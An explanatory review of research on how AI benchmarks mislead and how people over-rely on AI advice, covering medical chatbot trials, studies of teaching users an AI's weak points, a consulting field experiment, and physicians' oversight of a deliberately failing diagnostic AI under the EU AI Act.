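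An index can hide differences even between benchmarks. Lee points out in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that when GPT-6 Astra came out, it led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. Real work is also harder because the person who assigns it seldom spells out everything they want. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks than on those that required judgment or picking up a pattern from examples. Mowshowitz (2026) similarly complains in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted. Benchmark questions rarely test this, because their makers have to state the task precisely enough to have an answer key.

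The 17-point gap still rests on a small number of tasks from one organization. If the difference between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, an average over 11 tasks would have a standard error of 7.5 points. Another set of professional tasks gives a different ranking. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra came first across 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law, finance and biology, despite doing badly at software engineering. A law firm and a software company could therefore be right to choose different models, and neither could have learned which to choose from the index.

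## Chatbots that pass medical exams, used by the public

The people who tested models on research, legal or engineering tasks knew their fields well enough to write a proper brief, which patients usually can't do. Someone with a stomach ache may not know which symptoms matter, and a chatbot has only what they type. Language models now get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams, but in those questions a doctor has already supplied the necessary facts. By 2024, about one in six American adults was asking chatbots for health information at least once a month.

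*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three such models helped people work out what was wrong and where to seek care. Andrew Bean, of the Oxford Internet Institute, also led the review of 445 benchmarks.

### Ten scenarios and four groups

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid hemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). They revised each one until they agreed on the best course of action, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The scenarios also described the patient's lifestyle and medical history, so participants had to pick out the relevant facts.

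The 1,298 participants, all adults in the UK, each worked through up to two scenarios in the autumn of 2024. They were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the internet before it answers) or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Everyone then chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Naming one condition from the doctors' list was enough for a correct answer.

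The researchers also gave each scenario directly to the models:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition when given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned a relevant condition in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Chose the right course of action when given the whole scenario | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which works out to a little under half of cases. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action. Overall, 43% of those choices were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

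The study's most striking result, the fall from about 95% to about 34%, concerns naming conditions. A patient's safety depends more on where they go for help, and the models averaged only 56.3% on that question even when given the whole scenario. Anyone who took the 95% as a measure of how good the models' advice was would have over-trusted them even before patients used them.

### Where the right answer got lost

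The models named relevant conditions 18 to 32 percentage points less often when they had to rely on participants' messages. Participants' final answers then included a relevant condition at least 31 points less often than the conversations did. About half or more of the total drop therefore came after the model had already mentioned a relevant condition.

Participants had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants' final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. Two people seemed to judge the chatbot as they would a person, and one of their reasons was that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another participant had a better method, and apparently held back some facts to check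 the model's suggestions against them later.

People in the GPT-4o group did worse than the control group at naming conditions and no better at choosing care. Yet in a survey afterwards, they were more willing than the control group to recommend language models for medical purposes.

### What people typed

To see why the models did worse in conversation, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out facts needed for a correct answer. Seven of these participants mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes a participant whose scenario was about gallstones. The participant told the chatbot about severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour, but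 not where the pain was or how often it came, and the chatbot suggested indigestion.

The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model's first answer was right, but it added wrong suggestions after the participant gave more details. In two others, the model focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended calling both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency line.

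GPT-4o gave opposite advice to two people with the hemorrhage scenario. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One also wrote that the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst ever, and GPT-4o told that person to go to the emergency room. It told the other to rest in a dark room and consider a painkiller. The extra words were medically important, since a sudden onset is a typical sign of this kind of bleeding and a doctor would have asked about it, though the researchers treat the different replies as inconsistency. The advice to rest was dangerous even without that detail, because a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can mean meningitis.

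The medical facts behind each scenario were the same whether a model read the doctors' text or a participant's account of it. But participants' messages were unlike exam questions, which are almost never vague, incomplete or written by someone who doesn't know which facts matter. This difference explains the first loss but not the second, in which people passed over correct suggestions.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

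To see whether a simpler test could have predicted these results, the researchers gave the models 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models mostly scored above the 60% needed to pass. But in several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right. Exam scores and users' results were largely uncorrelated, so the scores did not indicate which topics would cause the most trouble. This is a problem of construct validity, because the exam measured medical knowledge but not the ability to get the relevant details from a patient.

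Simulated patients are a more realistic test, because the model has to hold a conversation. The researchers had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations and told it to use lay language and keep its messages short. These simulated users chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both well above the rates for real participants. Their results also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated users chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one.

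On scenarios where simulated users scored ten points higher, real users scored only two or three points higher at choosing care and no higher at naming conditions. Each estimate comes from only ten scenarios, and the margins of error are wide enough to allow for a moderate relationship between simulated and real scores. Still, a developer who relied on the simulation would have expected the chatbots to help people far more than they did.

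### Whether newer models ask better questions

The three models in the Oxford study are out of date, and OpenAI has retired the version of ChatGPT that participants used. According to The Star, OpenAI says its current models are about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. Ethan Goh, who leads a group at Stanford that evaluates AI, says people may describe their own health differently from an invented patient's. Their descriptions could be better or worse, since someone in pain knows where it hurts but may be too frightened or tired to type much. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models will probably score higher on medical benchmarks but doubt that this will necessarily help real users.

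Chatbots seem to help more when they ask questions. In one experiment in *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), people discussed their own health questions with an ordinary chatbot and with one designed to seek context. The ordinary chatbot asked no questions in 90.1% of its first replies, compared with 4.2% for the context-seeking one, which participants found more helpful.

Google tested the effect on accuracy with far more people. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app to one of five chatbots built on Gemini. One let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do, and the other four interviewed the user about their symptoms first. The researchers could check the answers for 1,228 users who reported a clinician's diagnosis, and they counted an answer as right if that diagnosis was among the chatbot's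 top five. The four interviewing chatbots were on average about 28% more accurate than the one that let the user lead. Their accuracy was similar whether they asked the standard questions taught in medical schools or chose their own.

The participants in *SymptomAI* had real symptoms, which answers one objection to the Oxford study. In 517 of the cases, the chatbots' lists were more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations but could not ask their own questions. But Breda and colleagues scored the chatbots' lists, not what users concluded from them. In the Oxford study, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of conversations, but participants left at least half of those mentions out of their answers. Better interviewing can help chatbots miss fewer relevant conditions, but *SymptomAI* offers no evidence about how often users leave out the conditions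 that chatbots do mention.

Models on sale in July 2026 often still gave advice before asking questions. For *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) wrote four cases that begin with a vague message and reveal the danger later. In one, a patient reports vomiting and suspects food poisoning, but turns out to have diabetes and to have skipped an insulin injection, a combination that can be fatal. That July, the researchers sent the opening messages to one model each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Nine of the twelve first replies recommended home care before the patient had answered any questions. None of the three models asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or regular medication in its first reply.

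A short general instruction to establish the facts before advising reduced the nine to zero. It was less effective at getting the models to ask the right questions, as only one of the three then asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication at the start. The test was small, with one run per case, and Hua and colleagues chose opening messages that invited reassurance. Early advice is not always unsafe. Even without the instruction, the models corrected eight of nine dangerous plans, such as going to sleep instead of seeking help, once the patient mentioned them. The models had trouble with messages that sounded harmless, but all three reacted cautiously to a patient who wrote only that their chest hurt.

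None of these studies repeats the Oxford experiment with a current model. A larger trial in China compared laypeople using the DeepSeek chatbot with others using a search engine. A copy of its registry record on Syfrah (2025) lists a target of 6,360 participants and a completion date of July 2025, but no results.

### How the answer format changes the score

Other recent studies test the models' advice about where to seek care without involving users. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* ran 45 cases through 16 ChatGPT models, ten times each. The best model was right 78% of the time, and newer models were no better overall. Health Capital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* found that GPT-5 gave both right and wrong advice on identical input in 42% of cases, an inconsistency that a user who asks once would not see.

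In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested the health version of ChatGPT that OpenAI launched in January. They reported that it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 52% of emergencies. For example, it advised some patients with failing breathing or a dangerous complication of diabetes to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In a statement quoted by Advisory Board (2026), OpenAI objected that people are meant to use the product with follow-up questions.

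The 52% comes from only four cases, each in 16 versions. It also comes from a format that required the model to choose a letter from A to D and forbade clarifying questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran the basic versions of these four cases on six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6:

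| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter | 17% |
| Patient's own style | One letter | 21% |
| Patient's own style | Free text | 50% |

The large jump came with free text, which is how people use chatbots. But every free-text answer counted as a failure had recommended same-day care, which the scorers placed in the "24 to 48 hours" category. Many answers also told the patient to seek emergency care if another sign was present, and the scale has no category for such conditional advice. In a separate test with an asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the wrong letter in all 25 runs, but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could answer in its own words.

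A single under-triage rate is therefore a poor guide to how often a chatbot would mislead a patient. Conditional advice may be medically sound, but it works only if the patient reads to the end, checks for the right sign and acts on what they find. The Oxford participants often did not use correct suggestions, so there is little reason to assume that patients will do this.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

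A person who isn't sure what is wrong can admit it and ask someone who knows. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 participants, on whether AI advice makes people less likely to admit that they don't know. The experiments used six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that online text seldom mentions so that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always be wrong.

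In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. In a repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%. In the other three experiments, some participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows the share of questions people declined to answer.

| Experiment | No AI, no money | AI, no money | No AI, money | AI, money |
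|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| AI on request, with a reminder of the payments at each question | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| AI advice shown automatically, with the same reminders | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Payments made people with access to the AI consult it less often and answer more accurately. Payments combined with reminders also made them more willing to decline questions, though still much less willing than people without AI. In the experiment with AI on request and reminders, people with AI got 16% of the questions right and declined 8%, so they would have lost an average of about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for people without AI.

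The first of these three experiments also measured participants' confidence. When no money was at stake, people without AI rated their confidence at 29.6 out of 100 and got 28% of the questions right, so on average their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. People with AI rated theirs at 75.9 and got 10% right. The payment rule made answering worthwhile for anyone who thought they were more likely to be right than wrong, and people with AI who played for money still rated their confidence at 73.5. Answering made sense given what they believed, so their mistake was trusting the advice too much rather than being careless about the money.

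That mistake is understandable, because most participants had probably met AI systems that were usually right, and nobody told them that these questions were of a kind AI tends to get wrong. GPT-5.5 and other recent models got many of the six questions right, although all those tested failed on the hardest. Marcoccia and colleagues also counted blank answers and random typing as declining to answer, which may have inflated that rate for people without AI. They have not tested whether people would stop saying "I don't know" as readily if the AI's advice were usually correct, when following it would often be sensible.

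## Whether people can learn a system's weak points

With practice and feedback on each answer, the people who took the film quiz might have learned that AI tends to get such details wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues studied this kind of learning in *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), using a game in which the only thing to learn is when to overrule a machine.

### Overruling Marvin

Players watch objects go by on a production line and decide whether each one is defective. The objects differ in features such as size, shape and color. A simulated AI system called Marvin recommends an answer, and the player can either accept it or press a "compute" button to get the right one. Accepting earns 4 cents if Marvin is right and costs 16 cents if Marvin is wrong, while computing earns nothing, so accepting makes money on average only when Marvin is more than 80% likely to be right. The game randomly chooses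 what makes an object defective, so players can't rely on their own skill. The only thing they can learn from the feedback after each object is where Marvin fails.

In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One player lost money on a small red circle and began to overrule Marvin on those, then lost more money on small blue ones. The player learned to overrule Marvin on those too, made another mistake on a red one, and only then treated all small circles alike. Most of this player's mistakes came in the first 45 rounds.

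Bansal and colleagues hired 25 online workers for each version of the game and dropped the lowest-scoring quarter, so their results describe the better players. Players earned less when the region where Marvin failed had two separate parts, such as "red squares, and also small circles", than when it had one. They also earned less when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible patterns to consider. They earned more when an added condition narrowed a single region, because Marvin then made fewer mistakes.

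The researchers also varied how regular the errors were. In three versions, Marvin was wrong on 100%, 85% or 70% of the objects in the failure region and never outside it. More randomness made the pattern harder to learn, but the share of players who made the best choice still rose toward 100%. In a fourth version, Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects inside the region and 15% of those outside it, and that share stayed close to half throughout.

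The payoffs may explain part of that failure. When Marvin is right 85% of the time outside the region, accepting its advice there earns only 1 cent on average, versus 4 cents in the other versions, so a player who computed every answer instead lost very little. Later research has not settled the matter, and *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that few studies have compared how different patterns of error affect users.

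### An update that moves the errors

What users learn about a system applies only to the version they learned it from. Bansal's group also found that an update that makes a system more accurate can still lower the performance of the person and system together if it adds errors where users have learned to expect none (*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, 2019).

Suppose a system is right on 90 of every 100 inputs, and its user has learned to do the other ten by hand. At Marvin's rates, accepting the 90 earns 360 cents. An update then fixes all ten errors but introduces five new ones elsewhere, so the system is now right on 95. The user still does the old ten by hand and accepts everything else, including the five new errors. The user now earns 85 × 4 − 5 × 16, or 260 cents. A user who knew which five inputs the new version gets wrong would earn 380.

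Backward compatibility is the share of inputs the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In this example, it is 85 out of 90, or 94%. Developers can raise it by adding a penalty during training for errors on inputs that the old version handled correctly, though this may reduce overall accuracy. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much users have learned about the old version's weak points. Users who never found them are better off with the more accurate version.

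### Fifty inputs and no failures

Marvin's players saw failures often. If the sizes and shapes came up equally often, small circles would be a quarter of all objects. Players also got immediate feedback and had a button that was always right. Most people who use an AI system have none of these advantages.

If 2% of inputs fall in a failure region, a user who meets 50 inputs has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of meeting none from that region, a 37% chance of meeting exactly one, and only an 8% chance of meeting three or more. The player who worked out the small circles needed at least five mistakes to do so.

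Even a user who meets such an input may not learn of the weak point, because the system may happen to get it right or the user may not notice the error. Suppose the system fails on half the inputs in the region and the user notices one failure in three. The user then has an 85% chance of noticing no failures in 50 inputs overall, and would need about 900 inputs to have a 95% chance of noticing at least one.

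Many failures go unnoticed because the outcome doesn't reveal them. A patient who follows a chatbot's advice to rest and then recovers can't tell whether the advice was right or the illness was harmless. A weak clause in a contract may not matter for years, if it ever does. Even with quick feedback, people in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues revised their beliefs too little.

### Unfamiliar inputs and long explanations

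A user who has seen few failures has to judge by other signs, such as whether an input looks unusual. Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You'd Better Stop!*, tested in a randomized experiment how people use a model's advice when inputs differ from its training data. Models usually do worse on such inputs, but participants relied on the model more for them than for inputs similar to the training data. Making participants aware that the model might perform differently on the two kinds of data reduced this over-reliance. Letting them see charts of the data and of the model's performance did not seem to help.

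People can also look for signs of error in the answer itself. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), the study behind UC Irvine's account of over-trust, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people to estimate the chance that answers from three language models were right. Each participant saw 40 questions, with the model's answer and an explanation. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, a probability they calculated from its output. Chatbot users don't normally see this probability.

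The models' internal confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an area under the curve of about 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only about 0.59 to 0.60, little better than guessing. They also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. But the researchers had chosen questions on which the models were often unsure, and the models got only 50% to 63% right, so someone used to better performance would naturally have expected too much.

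A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Across the models, the area under the curve, which measures this ability, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

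The model's wording about its certainty was a more useful sign. Steyvers and colleagues selected cases in which this wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, so that "I am not sure" appeared with answers the model was likely to get wrong. In those cases, people estimated the model's accuracy more closely and were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. But the matched wording did not make participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is of little use to people who have no better one, and chatbot users have no compute button to give them one.

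### Consultants with GPT-4

In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran a field experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. About half did a task that the researchers had designed to be beyond GPT-4. These consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet seemed complete, but details in the interviews changed the conclusion. GPT-4 tended to miss this when given only the instructions and the files.

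The researchers randomly assigned 373 consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after training. The training used videos and documents to explain how to use GPT-4 effectively. Graders who did not know the correct recommendation also rated how clear, coherent and persuasive each consultant's recommendation was.

| Group | Correct recommendation | Average time | Rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
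| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 with training | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

These consultants could do the task well on their own, so the advice made their work worse. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua explained, according to MIT Sloan, that people would "kind of switch off their brains and follow what AI recommends". The ratings suggest a manager would have had trouble catching the mistakes, because AI made even the wrong recommendations more persuasive.

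The difference between the two groups with GPT-4 is less certain, since a gap that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time if the training had no effect. But on a separate set of 18 product-development tasks that suited GPT-4, the same training slightly improved the quality of people's work. Training people to get good output from a tool may therefore make them use it more, whether or not it suits the task.

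The consultants did only one task of this kind with GPT-4, so they had no chance to learn from a mistake. The researchers had also tested and adjusted the task beforehand to make sure it was beyond the model's abilities. The fall in accuracy therefore shows what can happen on such a task, but not how often consultants encounter one. Much stronger models have also long since replaced GPT-4.

### Knowing how a system works

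Explaining how a tool works might reveal weak points that training in how to use it doesn't. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, tested this with 48 people who knew little about AI writing assistants. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use an assistant. The others watched a nine-minute version that also explained how a language model generates the suggestions and how the program filters them. Everyone then had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter with the assistant. The researchers had it insert one spelling or grammar mistake into two of every five suggestions.

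People who saw the longer video understood the assistant better and found it easier to use. But they also accepted more suggestions that contained mistakes, relative to the length of their letters, and their finished letters needed more corrections. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they asked for suggestions, how much they edited them, or how good their letters were in other respects. Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the assistant may have led people to trust it too much.

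That explanation is plausible but needs a larger study. In a pilot with eight people, the difference went the other way. Of the suggestions people accepted, 11% contained mistakes in the longer-video group, compared with 22% in the other group. In the main experiment, 42% of the longer-video group were native English speakers, compared with 67% of the other group. The researchers found no significant effect of native language on how many suggestions with mistakes people accepted, but with 24 people in each group, they could have missed one.

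The extra five minutes covered where suggestions come from, which does little to help people judge how often the suggestions contain mistakes. *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* draws a similar distinction, based on a study of people who played a word game with an AI partner. It proposes that people need to analyze how a system behaves as well as understand the technology. Players who won more often had better estimates of their partner's abilities, which fits this view but may also mean that good players are better at judging a partner.

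### Teaching people before they start

A more direct approach is to teach people from examples. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), Vivian Lai, Han Liu and Chenhao Tan returned to the task of telling genuine hotel reviews from invented ones. Before the test, some participants studied guidelines from scientific papers or examples selected by a program, with explanations of the patterns a model had found. One pattern, which few people would guess, was that invented reviews were more likely to name the city. The tutorials improved people's judgments with or without the model's help during the test. Tutorials based on a simple model helped more than those based on a more accurate but more complicated one.

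These tutorials taught people to do the task better, which gave them a better alternative to the model's advice, but did not directly teach them where the model fails. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) told users how an AI system performs on particular groups of inputs. These descriptions helped people spot failures and rely on the system where it was more accurate. However, the systems were simulated, so the researchers knew their weak points in advance, whereas someone would have to find a real system's weak points before describing them to users.

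People find it difficult to identify a system's weak points for themselves. In an earlier experiment by Hussein Mozannar and colleagues, participants studied examples and described in their own words where an AI system was better or worse than people. Only half of the descriptions were accurate, and the participants who wrote accurate ones did significantly better at the task afterwards. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, therefore automated both finding these strengths and weaknesses and describing them.

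### How the algorithm finds and describes a region

Their method, IntegrAI, starts with examples whose right answers are known. The researchers record what people answer without AI and when people choose to use the AI's answer. A program then converts each example into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be treated as the coordinates of a point. Similar examples get similar numbers. The AI's answer supplies further coordinates, so a region of points can be limited to cases in which the AI gave a certain answer.

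A region consists of all the points close enough to a center. In symbols, a point *e* belongs to it if

‖*w* ∘ (*e* − *c*)‖ < γ,

where *c* is the center, *w* gives more weight to some coordinates than to others, ∘ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate, and γ is the radius. Each region has a rule attached, either "use the AI's answer" or "ignore it". The algorithm looks for the center, weights, radius and rule that would prevent the most errors compared with what people already do.

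Suppose the AI is right on 90 of the 100 road images in a region, and people are right on 70. If people use the AI's answer on a random fifth of these images, they get 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 70, or 74, right. The rule "use the AI's answer" would raise this to 90, a gain of 16. The search thus finds places where people trust the AI too little as well as places where they trust it too much. Where the AI often fails but people already ignore it, a rule doesn't help.

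The algorithm also limits the size of each region and requires most of the examples in it to support the same rule. In one test, a region had to cover between 1% and 20% of all examples, and at least 80% of those it covered had to support the rule. After finding one region, the algorithm looks for another that adds to the gain, and it stops when it has enough regions or no new one adds enough.

A language model then receives captions for 15 examples inside the region and five outside it, and writes a description that distinguishes the two groups. The program looks for the outside example that fits this description best and the inside example that fits it worst, adds both to the lists, and asks for a new description. One region contained night-time images of highways without cars. The first description included the highway, the night and the weather but not the missing cars, because captions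 rarely mention what isn't there. The program then found an image from outside the region of a busy city street at night, and after two rounds the description specified an uncongested highway.

Each region becomes a short lesson. The learner judges an example with the AI's help and finds out whether they and the AI were right. The learner then reads the description and the rule, sees how accurate people and the AI are in that region, and browses more examples. At the end, they repeat the lessons they got wrong.

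### Traffic lights and exam questions

Mozannar and colleagues tried the lessons on two tasks. In one, people decided whether a blurred road image contained a traffic light. In the other, they answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU with help from GPT-3.5, which also gave a one-sentence explanation. Some participants saw the rules on screen as recommendations during the test, with or without lessons beforehand. Each traffic-light group had 50 people, and each person judged 20 images.

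| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| With AI and lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| With AI and recommendations | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| With AI, lessons and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |

The lessons raised accuracy on the traffic lights by a statistically significant 5.4 percentage points. People who had taken them also pressed the button to use the AI's answer more often, for 25.5% of the images compared with 16.5% for those who had not. The lessons made no difference on the exam questions. Recommendations alone had no significant effect on the traffic lights and seemed to lower accuracy on the exam questions, although that fall could be due to chance.

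It is less clear whether the written rules caused the improvement. A comparison group practiced on examples selected by another algorithm and got feedback, but read no descriptions. This group reached 80.4%, which was not significantly better than having no lessons, and Mozannar and colleagues conclude that familiarity with the task can't explain why their own lessons worked. But the two kinds of lesson differed by only 2.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.9, so practice with feedback may account for much of the gain.

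People could contribute more on the traffic-light task than on the exam questions. They were about as good as the AI at finding traffic lights, so knowing which to trust on a given image could make the pair more accurate than either alone. On the exam questions, people working alone scored 20 points lower than GPT-3.5, and overruling it would usually have been a mistake. Mozannar and colleagues add that GPT-3.5's explanations sometimes included a statement that it could not answer, so people could already tell when to try harder.

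A rule also has to use something people can recognize before they know the answer. All the participants, including those without lessons, read a card about the AI's accuracy. For the traffic-light task, the card listed 90% accuracy for images with more than five traffic lights, 62% for one to four, and 86% for none. These figures may be correct, but someone who can tell that an image contains three traffic lights doesn't need the AI. The card's figure for daytime or overcast weather, 75%, is easier to apply, but it is close to the average of 78%.

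### Paying people to find confident mistakes

IntegrAI can find a region only if its data contains enough examples from it, so it can miss unrepresentative inputs, which people then have to look for. In *Beat the Machine* (2015), Joshua Attenberg, Panos Ipeirotis and Foster Provost paid members of the public to search the web for pages that a classifier would get wrong, such as hate speech that it would label safe for advertisers. People earned more when the classifier was more confident in its wrong answer.

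The payments favored high-confidence mistakes because ordinary checks miss them. A company can send every page that the classifier labels with low confidence to a human reviewer, but it has no reason to recheck the high-confidence ones. If one in 500 high-confidence labels is wrong, a reviewer who checks them at random has to read an average of 500 pages to find one error. A person who suspects that the classifier relies on slurs can look specifically for hateful pages that contain none. The searchers' submissions contained a higher proportion of errors than a sample that reviewers checked in the usual way.

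Google's competition for everyday questions that models still get wrong similarly uses the public's ingenuity. But entrants find individual mistakes, and someone still has to work out what those mistakes have in common before users can learn from them.

Describing a weak point also requires examples the system gets right. When Mozannar and colleagues tested their description method on a set of images that all contained apples, it produced "apple" if it could compare them with images from outside the set and "fruit" if it could not. If a system failed only on apples, a user who learned the description "fruit" would stop trusting it on pears and bananas too.

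## Physicians supervising an AI that stops working

Users' knowledge of a system's weak points can go out of date when the system is updated or breaks down. A technical fault, a cyberattack or a gradual change in the patient population can make a reliable system unreliable without changing how its output looks. The usual safeguard is human-in-the-loop review, in which a physician sees each output and can change it before it affects a patient. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on health care quality, warns that this safeguard depends on people reviewing AI output effectively and consistently, which they do not always do.

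### What the AI Act asks of overseers

European law rests on the same assumption. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able "to properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and to detect malfunctions and unexpected performance. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name, and to override or stop the system. For systems that identify people from biometric data, the article generally requires two competent people to confirm each match separately, but it has no such rule for medical systems.

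The article requires providers to make oversight possible, but it does not specify how many errors an overseer has to catch. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that this focus on providers does not adequately address how a system's design and the conditions of its use cause automation bias.

The duty does not apply yet. Under an amendment published by the Council of the EU (2026), it takes effect on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as biometric identification. For AI in medical devices, it takes effect on 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026). Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly. The duty could change before it takes effect, because the Commission proposed in December 2025 to make the medical device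 rules the main framework for these devices, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026).

### Forty heart sounds

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether physicians notice when an AI system stops working. Their 48 participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. A screen showed two graphs of each sound, and an AI system also classified it.

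Before they started, participants read that the AI had been right 96% of the time when its developers tested it, correctly identifying 97% of abnormal sounds and 89% of normal ones. These figures were based on published results for AI of this kind. But the researchers set the AI's verdicts themselves and made them less accurate with every ten recordings, until all of the last ten were wrong. The graphs shown with those ten also came from different recordings than the sound, which gave participants another clue that something had failed.

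The researchers randomly assigned half the participants to see the AI's verdict before they heard the recording. The other half first classified the recording and rated their confidence, then saw the verdict and could change their answer. The second procedure is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept AI advice. The initial answers also showed how well physicians did without help.

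| Recordings | AI's accuracy | AI's false alarms | Abnormal sounds the AI missed | Physicians' accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 90% | 1 | 0 | 81.5% |
| 11–20 | 60% | 3 | 1 | Above the AI's, below unaided physicians' |
| 21–30 | 50% | 3 | 2 | Above the AI's, below unaided physicians' |
| 31–40 | 0% | 5 | 5 | 58.3% |

Schlicker and colleagues suggest two ways to define successful oversight: the physician and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or they do no worse than the physician alone. While the AI worked well, the physicians scored below the 90% they would have reached by accepting its every verdict. Once it began to fail, they corrected some of its mistakes but still did worse than physicians working without it. The pair did not meet both standards in any block.

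Harder recordings do not seem to explain the fall in accuracy. The researchers had piloted the recordings to make the blocks similarly difficult, and the initial answers of those who judged first did not become significantly less accurate.

Few participants realized that the AI had become less reliable. Afterwards, six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned it without prompting, and 18 (37.5%) reported a decline when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

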